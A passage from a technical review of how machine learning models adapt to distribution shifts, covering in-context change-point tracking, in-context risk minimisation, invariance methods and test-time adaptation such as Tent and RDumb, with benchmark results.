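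Information about the timing of a change can also help a model that was never trained for this task. Dudley and colleagues gave a pretrained forecasting model data on infectious diseases in Thailand around known policy changes. Adding each time step's distance from the policy change reduced the error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before the change. Every version also received the expected direction of the effect. The advantage faded as observations from after the change arrived, since the model could then infer the new conditions from them.

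### Old examples that keep interfering

A model trained without switches may adapt much less well. Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, trained small transformers on linear functions of two inputs and on quadratic functions, which weight the squared inputs. Every training sequence came from a single function. At test time, the model was given up to 20 examples of one kind, then up to 20 of the other, and had to predict a further example of the second kind.

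Without linear examples, more than two quadratic examples were enough to bring the error almost to zero, as expected with only two weights to estimate. Earlier linear examples raised the error, and additional quadratic examples lowered it again with diminishing returns. The effect also occurred when sequences switched from quadratic to linear.

The order of training strongly affected how well models recovered from a switch. Models trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest after a switch to quadratic functions. Models that saw both kinds in random order throughout training recovered least, and after many linear examples, further quadratic ones barely helped them. But the models that recovered fastest did much worse when the switch went from quadratic to linear, which Rød and colleagues attribute to the models forgetting the linear task. These models'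 apparent robustness may therefore partly reflect a bias towards the task they trained on last.

This interference doesn't contradict the log-loss argument for Bayesian prediction, which only covers sequences that can occur in training. The targets here contain no noise, so a few linear examples followed by a few quadratic ones will almost never fit a single function of either kind. The training data therefore don't determine what to predict after such a sequence. Rød and colleagues deliberately left switches out of training to see how the learned procedure would generalise. Their result shows that a model can handle two tasks separately without being able to switch between them, but it doesn't show that transformers are bad at switching. A fairer test would compare the same networks trained with and without switches.

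### Gradual drift and fixed forgetting

Conditions can also change a little with every example. In *Learning to Adapt*, Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026) analyse regression weights that drift according to

wᵢ = γ wᵢ₋₁ + random noise,

where γ is at most 1. They study a simplified form of attention that multiplies the influence of each example by a factor λ every time a new one arrives. With λ = 1 the model weights all examples equally, which is ordinary linear attention. With λ = 0.9, an example that is ten steps old has about a third of the influence of a new one.

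For γ < 1, Qin and colleagues prove that idealised training reaches the best weights for this model, and derive the resulting error. Their approximations and experiments suggest that the error is lowest for some λ below 1. With ten inputs, a hundred examples, γ = 0.95 and the noise level in their experiments, their formula gives a squared error of about 0.67 at λ = 0.9 and 0.98 at λ = 1. Always predicting zero would give 1.03, so a model that never forgets (λ = 1) hardly benefits from its context here.

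The trained model also had lower errors than two standard adaptive filters, least mean squares and recursive least squares. The filters kept the same settings at every rate of drift, which makes this comparison less impressive. At γ = 0.95, one of them had an error of 1.01, hardly better than predicting zero.

A model with a fixed λ doesn't infer whether anything has changed. It forgets at the same rate in stable periods as after an abrupt switch, which hurts its accuracy in both. With λ = 0.9, old examples still have about 35% of the total weight ten steps after a switch, and in a stable period the model effectively averages over only about ten examples. In practice, gated attention can compute the rate of forgetting from the data, which would let a model forget faster after an unexpected example, but the theory doesn't cover this.

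*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* instead extrapolates the drift. The model receives a time index for every row, including the unlabelled rows it has to predict, so it has some warning of the shift. If the rule connecting inputs to labels has been changing steadily, the model can continue the trend before it sees any labels from the new period. Across 18 datasets, its average accuracy in later periods was 0.744, compared with 0.688 for the strongest alternatives. Extrapolation can therefore handle some concept shifts that can't be detected from unlabelled inputs alone, if the trend continues.

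### Pretrained language models

Ordinary language models adapt to some switches without being trained specifically for these tasks. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave several small models 50 flips from a coin with 75% heads, followed by 50 from a coin with 25% heads. Bayesian updating fitted the models' predictions better when it discounted older flips. The best-fitting discount factors ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. At 0.91, the latest flip has about 9% of the total weight, which is reasonable for tracking a changing coin. At 0.31, it has 69%, so the prediction mostly follows the last flip or two. Such a model adapts to a switch almost immediately, but it would react the same way to an unusual flip from an unchanged coin.

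Stating the coin's bias in the prompt was less effective than showing flips. The statement had little effect on models without instruction tuning, which continued to give heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. An announced shift is therefore easier than an unannounced one only for a model that can use the announcement.

The results are similar for sequences of numbers. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2 a thousand numbers with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, then abruptly raised the mean to 700. The mean of the model's predictions moved quickly to the new value, but their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. Sarfati and colleagues interpret the wider spread as uncertainty about what the data represent.

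A single forgetting process could produce both effects. If the model still gives the old numbers 5% of the weight, the predicted mean is 680, which is already close to 700. But the standard deviation is about 133, a third too high, because the old numbers are so far from the new ones. So the slow recovery of the spread is not good evidence that the model represents a change point or is uncertain about one.

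*Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025) covers sequences in which an unobserved state keeps changing. Pretrained models predicted these sequences better than Baum–Welch, a standard statistical method for modeling them.

Language models can have the opposite problem when they have to retrieve a value rather than estimate a rate. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) reports that in all 39 models tested, earlier values disrupted recall of later ones more than the reverse. In *When Context Changes* (2026), Guo, Fang and colleagues repeatedly reassigned a variable in the prompt and asked for its current value. Qwen2.5-7B made 333 errors, and 331 of them were old values of the same variable. The prompts stated every change explicitly, so the model didn't have to detect a hidden shift.

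In the dialogue version of this task, the current value was often still present inside the model. When Qwen answered with an old value, a probe of its activations assigned the current one an average probability of 85%. Guo and colleagues trace the errors to attention, where several old values can together outweigh the current one. With 16 old values, for example, the current value gets only a fifth of the total attention even if it gets four times as much as each old one. Redirecting attention towards the current value corrected most of the errors without retraining.

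Newer models handle simple reassignments well. With 256 old values in the prompt, GPT-4o answered with an old one in 32 of 36 cases, while GPT-5 and Gemini made no errors. Frontier models still often fail at much harder tasks. Given logs of 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol found the current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, though both answered every question correctly when given the final state directly. Each operation in these logs depends on earlier ones, so the failures may reflect the difficulty of tracking many steps as much as interference from old values.

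### Reversing the causal arrow

In the coin and regression tasks, the context includes the right answer to every earlier prediction, so a model can adapt by refitting, as long as it gives less weight to examples from before the change. It may need to infer when the change happened and what the new bias or weights are, but neither requires knowing what causes what.

In the regression task, suppose X has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and Y = wX + noise, where the noise also has a variance of 1. At the change point, w goes from 1 to 3. This could happen because X causes Y and someone has strengthened the effect. But if the variables are normally distributed, a process that first draws Y and then draws X from it can produce exactly the same sequences with the same probabilities. The Bayes-optimal predictor is therefore the same in both cases, as with the infection and the scratching.

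The change looks more natural if X causes Y, because then only one mechanism has changed. If Y causes X, the variance of Y must have risen from 2 to 10 while the average X for a given Y fell from 0.5Y to 0.3Y, and these two changes must have matched exactly to leave the distribution of X as it was. Someone who assumes, as Schölkopf and colleagues do, that mechanisms don't carry information about each other would therefore suspect that X causes Y. But this suspicion wouldn't improve any prediction in the sequence.

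The causal direction would matter if somebody then set X to 2 by hand. Y would average 6 if X causes Y and 0 if Y causes X. But a network trained only on the original sequences would predict about 6 in both cases until it had labelled examples to refit on.

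## Unlabelled test images as context

The coin and regression tasks used labelled contexts, but Gupta and colleagues use unlabelled ones in *Context is Environment*. Their transformer classifies a series of images from one domain, such as characters handwritten by one person, and its context for each image contains only the earlier images. They call this method in-context risk minimisation (ICRM).

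Each training step picks a domain at random, draws a series of images from it, and trains the network to predict each image's label from that image and the ones before it. The labels serve as targets but never enter the context. At test time, images from a new domain arrive one by one and the weights stay fixed.

### Discarding what varies

Gupta and colleagues offer ICRM as an alternative to the invariance approach, which discards whatever varies between domains. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced invariant causal prediction in 2016. This method searches for a set of inputs that predicts the label by the same rule in every training domain. The label's direct causes form such a set if the domains differ only by interventions on other variables, because the mechanism that produces the label then stays the same. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in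 2019, extends the idea to images by training a network to learn features for which the same classifier is best in every training domain.

The usual illustration is Colored MNIST, in which a model sorts handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). The labels are deliberately noisy, so a digit's shape matches its label only 75% of the time. Colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain. In *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023) report that a standard network scored 84.6% in the training domains and 10.2% in the test domain. An invariant network that ignored colour scored about 73% in both.

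The approach has done less well on more realistic images. In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025), invariant risk minimisation raises accuracy on Colored MNIST from 30.9% to 64.7%, but makes almost no difference on two standard image collections (75.5% against 76.7% on PACS, and 58.4% against 57.7% on VLCS). Discarding what varies can also lose useful information. Müller and colleagues point out that different brands of MRI scanner produce slightly different images, so a diagnostic model should work slightly differently for each brand.

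Marginal transfer learning keeps this information by giving the predictor the current input plus an average of the features of other unlabelled inputs from the same domain. Gupta and colleagues object that an average loses the individual examples. They show that to count how many earlier values exceed the current one, a model that relies on averages needs a number of averaged features that grows with the length of the context, whereas an attention layer can compare the current value with each earlier one directly.

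### Approaching a domain's best predictor

With no context, the ideal ICRM predictor is the one standard training aims for, which pools all the domains and predicts from the image alone. As the context from a training domain grows, the loss falls to that of the best predictor for that domain, assuming some function of the context converges to the domain information that matters for the current image. Under further conditions, even one context image helps, and each additional one helps a little more.

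New domains are harder because a model can't tell from unlabelled images alone which label belongs to which group. Suppose a model classifies cells by size. In the only training hospital, healthy cells average 10 in size and cancerous ones 14, and the two kinds are equally common and equally variable. In a new hospital, the unlabelled sizes cluster around 11 and 16. The algorithm in Gupta and colleagues' proof fits two bell curves to these sizes and picks the labelling that is closer to a training domain. If the smaller cells are healthy, the averages (11, 16) are about 2.2 away from (10, 14). If the larger cells are healthy, (16, 11) is about 6.7 away. The algorithm therefore labels the larger cells cancerous.

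They prove that with an unlimited context, this algorithm makes the best possible predictions in any new domain that is closer to some training domain than to any training domain with its labels swapped. With the one training hospital, this requires only that cancerous cells be larger on average in the new hospital. A hospital where healthy cells average 100 and cancerous cells 101 would qualify, even though it isn't close to the training hospital in the ordinary sense. If cancerous cells were smaller in the new hospital, the algorithm would get the labels backwards, and no amount of unlabelled data would reveal the mistake.

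The theorem assumes that each class follows a normal distribution, although an extension covers images that are smooth, reversible transformations of such data. It proves that a suitable algorithm exists, but not that a trained transformer implements it. The algorithm relies entirely on resemblance to familiar domains and does not infer what changed or why. Similarly, the method in *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025), which adapts invariant risk minimisation to unlabelled data, can handle unseen domains only if the training domains cover the space of possible domains well enough.

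### House prices and neighbourhoods

Gupta and colleagues also argue that context can uncover a stable relationship that standard training misses. Their example is a regression,

y = αx₁ + βμ₂ + noise,

where μ₂ is the domain's average of a second input, x₂. To make this concrete, let each domain be a neighbourhood, y the price of a house, x₁ its size and x₂ its occupants' income. The price then depends on the average income in the neighbourhood but not on the occupants' own income. All quantities are measured relative to their overall averages, and the average size is the same everywhere.

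A standard regression on size and occupants' income doesn't have the neighbourhood average, so it uses the occupants' income as a rough substitute. If richer people within a neighbourhood tend to live in larger houses, this also distorts the coefficient for size, which comes out as

α − σ₁₂βδ / (σ₁²(σ₂² + δ) − σ₁₂²).

Here σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of size and income within a neighbourhood, σ₁₂ is their covariance, and δ is the average of μ₂². If α, β, δ and both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.5, the regression estimates the coefficient as 0.71 instead of 1. Adding the neighbourhood's average income as an input corrects the estimate to 1 and reduces the weight on the occupants' own income to zero. A model can estimate the average from the other houses in its context without seeing their prices.

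They add that ICRM can do better than standard regression here even without context, because its error doesn't depend on how much the sizes vary. But this assumes that the model substitutes zero for the missing average, whereas the ideal predictor without context is the pooled predictor. With the numbers above, substituting zero would give a larger error than standard regression unless the sizes in the new neighbourhoods had more than eight times their usual variance.

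Gupta and colleagues compare the extra inputs to what John Stuart Mill called the total cause. Smoking doesn't cause cancer in everyone, but its effect becomes more regular as one accounts for diet, genes and other causes. However, a coefficient can be stable without being causal. As in the regressions with a change point, a process in which price affects size, rather than the reverse, could produce the same data.

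### The mixed-context control

Gupta and colleagues tested ICRM on six image collections. One of them, FEMNIST, contains handwritten letters and digits, and none of its 35 test writers are among its 262 training writers. Another, Camelyon17, contains images of lymph node tissue that may show a tumour. Its training images come from three hospitals and its test images from another. Gupta and colleagues also trained a control version of ICRM on contexts that were random mixtures of images from all the training domains. At test time, both versions received images from a single domain. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

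| Dataset | What varies | Standard training | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 25 images | Mixed, no context | Mixed, 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | Writer | 79.3 | 78.7 | 87.2 | 77.6 | 81.1 |
| Rotated MNIST | Rotation | 94.2 | 93.6 | 96.1 | 88.9 | 92.6 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 68.6 | 92.0 | 90.7 | 92.9 | 90.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | Distortion | 31.8 | 38.3 | 39.2 | 38.4 | 39.3 |
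| ImageNet-R | Artistic style | 58.9 | 57.4 | 59.7 | 54.9 | 54.9 |
| CIFAR10-C | Distortion | 66.1 | 70.6 | 71.0 | 69.2 | 69.4 |

The handwriting results fit the theory. A zero and a capital O can look the same on their own, but other characters by the same writer help to tell them apart. Accuracy rises by 8.5 points with 25 images and by only another 0.6 with 100. Accuracy for the writer on whom the model does worst rises from 59.8% to 69.3%.

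On Camelyon17, ICRM is 23 points ahead of standard training with no other images from the test hospital in its context, so the context can't be the source of this advantage. With 25 images in context, ICRM loses about a point.

The control draws context images at random from all the domains. These images contain no information about the current image's domain, so training on them doesn't reward a network for inferring the domain from its context. The advantage over standard training falls from 7.9 points to 1.8 on handwriting with 25 context images, but it doesn't shrink on Camelyon17 or Tiny ImageNet-C.

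The control is also a better baseline than ICRM's own score without context. Training series contain about 100 images, so the networks make only about one training prediction in a hundred without context. This may be why the control also improves when it receives 25 images, by 3.5 points on handwriting and 3.7 on rotated digits. Training on same-domain contexts adds 6.1 points on handwriting when ICRM is compared with the control at the same context length, rather than the 8.5 points measured against ICRM's score without context.

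The reason for ICRM's gain on Camelyon17 is less clear. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training with context teaches the network to extract better features from each image. The transformer architecture alone doesn't explain the gain, because the same network trained without context scored 50.1%, no better than chance. The 68.6% for standard training is also uncertain, with a standard error of 7.8 points over three runs. An ordinary network improved from 67.5% to 89.9% when they changed only the averages and variances it uses to rescale its internal signals, recomputing them from 100 test images. Much of the Camelyon17 shift may therefore lie in simple image statistics. The same step reduced accuracy on Tiny ImageNet-C from 31.7% to about 2%. An invariance method scored only 53.9% on Camelyon17.

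A higher score on a shifted test set is not evidence that a model has inferred the domain, because features that work equally well in every hospital would produce the same score. More convincing evidence would be accuracy that depends on the context coming from the right domain. To test this, one could replace a writer's handwritten characters in the context with another writer's and see whether the model makes more mistakes.

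Finding the domain in the network's activations isn't enough either. A linear probe identified the training writer with up to 75% accuracy for ICRM and 70% for the control, yet the control recognises characters from new writers much less accurately. On rotated digits, the probe's accuracy was 98% for ICRM and 91% for the control.

Adding labels to the context made surprisingly little difference on handwriting, raising accuracy with 25 images from 87.2% to 87.8%. In the ward with the skin infection, it was impossible to determine the answer from unlabelled patients. With handwriting, the model had already learned from the training writers how style relates to the labels, and the new writers evidently follow similar patterns. Gupta and colleagues leave shifts in correlations to future work, so these experiments don't cover cases like Colored MNIST.

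### When unlabelled context can help

Müller and colleagues prove that unlabelled context can improve an ideal predictor only if two conditions hold:

- The context contains information about the domain that the current input lacks.
- Knowing the domain would improve the prediction for that input.

If the context identifies the domain with certainty, it is guaranteed to help whenever the domain matters for the prediction. Otherwise, it may not help, even if it carries some information about the domain and the domain matters for the prediction. Suppose hospitals differ in their scanner brand and, independently, in how strictly their doctors grade scans. A batch of scans reveals the brand, and so gives some information about the hospital, but the labels depend on how strict the grading is, which the brand doesn't help predict.

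Under covariate shift, P(Y|X) is the same in every domain, so context can't help an ideal predictor, though it may help a flawed one. For example, a model limited to straight lines fits a curve better if it can choose a different line for each domain.

In one experiment, y rises with x within each of five domains but falls with x in the pooled data, an instance of Simpson's paradox. A single x could belong to several domains, but a set of x values from one domain shows which domain it is. Using such a set as context greatly reduced the error, even in a domain left out of training.

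Context didn't help on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, because one picture shows which kind it is. On OfficeHome, one picture often wasn't enough to identify the domain, but telling the model the domain didn't improve its predictions. Whether one image identifies the domain, and whether knowing the domain helps, may also explain Gupta and colleagues' results. One character rarely identifies its writer, but one tissue image may well identify its hospital, and one picture usually shows how it has been distorted.

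Context can also show that a domain is new. Müller and colleagues trained a model to predict bicycle rentals from the weather in every season except winter. The model's summary of the context distinguished winter from the other seasons perfectly, while features of single inputs did little better than chance. But the squared error rose from 2.1 to 5.7 in winter, because detecting a new season provides no information about how people rent bicycles in the cold.

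Detecting a shift is more useful if a safer model is available. On Colored MNIST, the standard network made the predictions in familiar domains, and the invariant network took over when the context looked new. This combination scored 84.1% in the training domains and 73.1% in the test domain. When the detector used single images, the test score was 14.0%. A single image can't reveal the shift because the shift is in how often colour and shape suggest the same label. They agree in 70% and 65% of images in the two training domains, and in 30% in the test domain.

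The 30% agreement between colour and shape could support a much better prediction. If shape still indicates the right label 75% of the time, colour must now do so only 10% of the time, so reversing the colour-based prediction would be right 90% of the time. But colour and shape would also agree in 30% of images if colour were still right 90% of the time and shape were now right only 25% of the time. Reversing the colour-based prediction would then be right only 10% of the time. The unlabelled images are the same in both cases, so adapting correctly requires information about which relationship changed. The training domains provide some evidence that it was colour, since the reliability of colour varied between them and the reliability of shape didn't.

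### Later work

Nobody appears to have directly replicated ICRM, but related work has continued. Yan and Guo (2025) return to averaging in *Context-Aware Self-Adaptation for Domain Generalization*, which adapts a trained model using the mean features of a small batch of images. They report state-of-the-art results on standard benchmarks, so averaging can evidently work well despite the information it loses. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) develops a theory in which a transformer maps the distribution of the unlabelled inputs in its context to a predictor.

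Liu and Yang prove a bound on the squared error of class averages estimated from a mix of labelled and unlabelled examples. The bound is proportional to 1/(N + M^(1/4)), where N is the number of labelled examples and M the number of unlabelled ones. In this bound, 10,000 unlabelled examples count for as much as ten labelled ones, though they could be worth more in practice.

*Scaling to Adapt* (2026) studies a model with fixed weights that predicts how images of a simulated world will change. Its context includes actions and their outcomes, so it is closer to a labelled context than ICRM's is. The model trained on individual mechanisms, and its accuracy on unseen pairs of them rose from 31.6% with no context to 69.3% with the longest. In another test, the unseen rule was a gate that blocks horizontal movement. Context again raised overall accuracy, but it lowered accuracy in the cases where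 the gate should have stopped the movement, and the model often predicted motion through the gate.

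## Updating weights on unlabelled test data

ICRM keeps a network's weights fixed and supplies unlabelled test images as context. Most test-time adaptation methods for images instead change a few of the weights as the test images arrive. They usually start from an existing classifier that wasn't trained to adapt, so it can't have learned from many training domains how conditions tend to vary. Any information about the shift must therefore come from the test images or from assumptions built into the method.

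A related approach, test-time training, does prepare the network by also training it on a task that needs no labels, such as recognising how far an image is rotated. The network continues training on that task at test time. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), success depends on how relevant the label-free task is to the main task.

### Renormalising the features

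Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which put the network's internal features on a common scale. If x is the value of a feature, the layer outputs

γ (x − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data, and γ and β are a scale and a shift learned in training. The simplest kind of test-time adaptation replaces μ and σ with the mean and standard deviation of the current batch of test images. This step alone produced the 22-point gain of Gupta and colleagues' ordinary network on Camelyon17.

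Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs by a single feature, which averages 8 for cats and 12 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 2 within each class. Cats and dogs were equally common in training, so the overall mean was 10, and the classifier calls anything above the mean a dog. It is wrong 16% of the time. Now fog adds 2 to the feature in every image. With the old mean, the classifier mistakes half of the cats for dogs, and its error rises to 26%. The mean of a foggy batch is 12, so renormalising moves the boundary to 12 and brings the error back to 16%.

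The calculation doesn't identify fog, and it would make the same correction for a new camera that added 2 to the feature. But whether the correction helps depends on what kind of change has occurred. If the weather is clear and the batch contains only dogs, its mean is also 12, and renormalising raises the error from 16% to 50%. Fog is an intervention on the image and a batch of dogs is a label shift, but renormalising corrects both as if the image had changed. A cleverer method could distinguish them here by the standard deviation, which is 2.8 in the foggy batch and 2 in the batch of dogs.

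### Making predictions more confident

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) adds a step that changes γ and β. After renormalising, it computes the entropy of each prediction, −Σ p log p over the classes, which is low when the model is confident. It then moves γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers the batch's average entropy. γ and β make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and the rest stay frozen. The new values take effect with the next batch.

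Confidence is a useful signal because confident predictions are right more often. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of −0.93 between a batch's entropy, which is lower when predictions are more confident, and its accuracy. CLIP is a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short descriptions of the classes. But entropy and accuracy can also fall together.

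Take a classifier whose log-odds for "dog" are a score z plus a shift β, which starts at 0. It receives three images: a dog with z = 2, a cat with z = 0.4 and another cat with z = −0.5. Its probabilities for "dog" are 0.88, 0.60 and 0.38, so it gets the first cat wrong. With two classes, the slope of the entropy with respect to the log-odds is

−(z + β) p(1 − p),

so each image pushes β towards whatever the classifier currently guesses for it. Two guesses of "dog" outweigh one of "cat". After six steps with a step size of 1, β has reached 0.51 and the probabilities are 0.92, 0.71 and 0.503. The average entropy has dropped from 0.57 to 0.52, and the classifier now calls all three images dogs. From here on no image pushes back, and the entropy keeps falling as the classifier becomes certain that everything is a dog. The usual name for this is collapse.

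In Wang and colleagues' experiments, renormalising accounted for most of the improvement on small images. At the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted photographs, it cut the error from 40.8% to 17.3%, and Tent cut it further to 14.3%. Tent also helped a model trained on photographs of house numbers to read handwritten digits, lowering its error from 18.2% to 10.0%. But when a model trained on handwritten digits had to read house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%. This is roughly what we would expect from the three images, since a model that gets most of its guesses wrong has little to gain from becoming more confident in them.

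### What the benchmarks change

| Benchmark | What changes | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-C | Noise, blur, weather or digital distortion: 15 types at 5 severities | Intervention on the image |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs collected years later by the same procedure | Natural, with no known cause |
| Camelyon17 (WILDS) | Hospital, including its stains, scanners and patients | Several real changes at once |
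| CivilComments (WILDS) | Whether toxic comments mention certain demographic groups | Spurious correlation |
| Colored MNIST, Waterbirds | How colour or background goes with the label | Spurious correlation |
| Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC) | One corruption fades as another grows | Unannounced interventions on the image |
| Streams ordered by class | Which classes are common at the moment | Label shift |

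WILDS is a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice. The corruption benchmarks are much more popular, and they suit these methods well because each corruption changes the image but not its label. Researchers also vary how the images arrive. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) describes a "mild" scenario, with batches of shuffled images that all have the same corruption, and a "wild" scenario, with changing class frequencies, images that arrive one at a time, or mixed corruptions.

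### Which shifts the methods correct

By 2023 it was fairly clear that no existing method handled every common type of shift, even with the best possible settings, and that the benefits varied greatly with the model. Newer evaluations show in more detail where the gains occur.

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) tests all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. Renormalising raised average accuracy by 12.2 points, and Tent raised it by 13.3. Tent's gain was 4.0 points at the mildest severity and 24.9 at the worst, and it was far larger for noise (28 points) than for weather (5 points). Each method lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions, such as light fog or slightly altered brightness, where the unadapted model was already at least 90% accurate. These conditions had almost no shift to correct, so the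 methods could only replace good estimates of μ and σ with noisier ones.

They also tested EATA, a version of Tent that learns only from images whose predictions are confident and unlike earlier ones. Its accuracy was within about 0.1 points of plain renormalising, and Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that the filtering almost switched the entropy step off. The threshold they used may well explain this. Their filter skips an image if its predicted probabilities have a cosine similarity above 0.05 with the running average of earlier ones. With ten classes, any prediction has a similarity of at least 1/√10, or 0.32, with an even average. Once the average is roughly even, the filter therefore rejects everything. (With ImageNet's 1,000 classes the minimum is 0.03, so the same threshold lets some images through.)

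Huang and colleagues compared more than 20 methods on CLIP. The table shows average accuracy in percent. The natural shifts include sketches, artistic renditions and newly collected photographs.

| Method | What it adjusts | Natural shifts | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing | 57.2 | 25.5 |
| TPS | One vector per class | 63.0 | 27.4 |
| Tent | Normalisation layers | 57.6 | 26.9 |
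| SAR | Normalisation layers | 57.5 | 31.6 |
| DeYO | Normalisation layers | 57.9 | 35.0 |

Adjusting the normalisation layers helps with corruptions, which change the low-level statistics of an image, but does almost nothing for natural shifts. A sketch of a dog, for example, differs from a photograph in more than the mean and spread of its features. Wang and colleagues' original results for Tent had the same gap, with no improvement in accuracy on ImageNetV2.

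### Tuning, batch size and class order

These methods are hard to compare reliably because their accuracy depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) found that very simple methods could match sophisticated ones after proper tuning, and recommended choosing the settings on a separate set of corruptions. But this doesn't always work. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), the CoTTA method did better on long streams with its default learning rate than with one tuned on ImageNet-C.

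In real use there are no labels to tune on. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) found that the ranking of methods could change depending on whether their settings were chosen without labels or by an "oracle" that sees the test labels. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) describes the same problem in medical imaging, where the unlabelled signals used for tuning fluctuate under the shifts they are supposed to handle. Speed also matters. When *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* tested methods on a steady stream of data and accounted for the time each one took, SHOT, from 2020, beat SAR, from 2023. *The Illusion of Progress?* (2025) found that, under equal conditions, recent methods for models like CLIP were only marginally better than an early one.

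Batch size directly affects the estimates of μ and σ. In *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Test-Time Adaptation by Synergizing Active Learning and Model Selection* (2024), Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C was 27.8% with batches of 200 images and 35.9% when the size varied randomly between 50 and 200. Layer normalisation avoids this problem by computing its statistics within each image, but Tent still averages the entropy over a batch. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) found that Tent's performance with layer normalisation varied considerably across batch sizes from 1 to 16 and much less above 16.

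The hardest case is a stream of single images. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tests several methods this way on ImageNet-C. Tent averaged 24.1% accuracy across the corruptions but only 1.5% on fog. Some recent methods collapsed in up to two thirds of 100 runs on fog. Class order particularly hurt EATA, whose average accuracy fell from 38.2% with shuffled images to 30.8% when the images arrived one class at a time.

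Hwang and colleagues' own method, OriTTA, averaged 49.6% on the shuffled images and never collapsed in the fog runs. Before any test data arrives, it uses the network's final layer to compute where the features of each class should lie. It then pulls a test image's features towards the location for the predicted class, if they are already close to it. The method assumes that corruptions move the features but leave the boundaries between classes valid. This is again an assumption about which part of the process has changed, and OriTTA doesn't check it.

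Label shift can also make prediction easier. If the last fifty images were dogs, the next one is probably a dog. Most of the methods Huang and colleagues tried on CLIP did not use this information. They stayed close to the unadapted model and got worse as the class order became more extreme. MOON, which was designed for such streams, estimates which classes are currently common and reached 71.0% when each class arrived separately, far ahead of the others. It comes closer than Tent to inferring what has changed, but only because its designers expected the class frequencies to change.

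### Long streams

Tent keeps every change it makes to γ and β, so mistakes can accumulate. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced CCC to test adaptation over long runs. Each run has 7.5 million images, and the blend of corruptions changes gradually while the difficulty for an unadapted network stays constant. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
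|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Renormalising only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Renormalising carries nothing over from one batch to the next, so it can't collapse in this way. Tent starts with the same step but ends up far below the unadapted network, so its entropy updates must be responsible. ETA is EATA without a penalty that keeps the weights near their original values. RDumb is essentially ETA with all the weights reset every 1,000 batches, which raises accuracy on the medium stream from 1.1% to 38.9%. Among the earlier methods that carry updates from batch to batch, only EATA stayed above the unadapted network on all three streams. But when Press and colleagues tried it on a vision transformer, it fell below the unadapted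 model on the medium stream (38.5% against 42.0%).

Tests shorter than CCC can miss this collapse. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw none over 256 consecutive batches, but a CCC run has about 117,000. On an earlier stream a tenth as long as CCC, ETA looked stable and beat EATA. However, the speed of collapse depends on the method. When Huang and colleagues stopped resetting a method that tunes CLIP's text prompts, its accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images and ended near 3%.

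RDumb discards its updates on a fixed schedule, regardless of whether the corruption has changed. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset only when the predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes, and then mainly in the layers nearest the output. They report a relative improvement of 44% over the previous best method on the hard version of CCC. But a long run of images that really are all dogs could also trigger a reset. OriTTA's check is less vulnerable to this because it stores one image for each class it has predicted and tests whether the model can still tell those images apart. Both checks measure whether the model is deteriorating and give little information about how the images have changed.

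### Spurious correlations and causal assumptions

Confidence is a poor guide when a model is confident for the wrong reason. If a classifier has learned that comments mentioning a certain group are toxic, lowering the entropy of its predictions reinforces that association. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the unadapted model was 55.4% accurate on its worst group of comments in CivilComments. Tent and SAR left this figure unchanged, and SHOT lowered it to 13.9%. SHOT also encourages a model to use all the classes, which is probably harmful when toxic comments are a small minority.

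*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) reports similar failures on images. On Waterbirds, where land and water birds usually appear against matching backgrounds, earlier methods did worse than no adaptation. On Colored MNIST, none exceeded 50% accuracy in the worst group, which is what guessing would achieve. The paper's method, DeYO, makes the causal assumption that an object's shape determines its label. It destroys the shape in a copy of each image and learns only from images whose predictions change a lot as a result. DeYO was the first to beat guessing on Colored MNIST.

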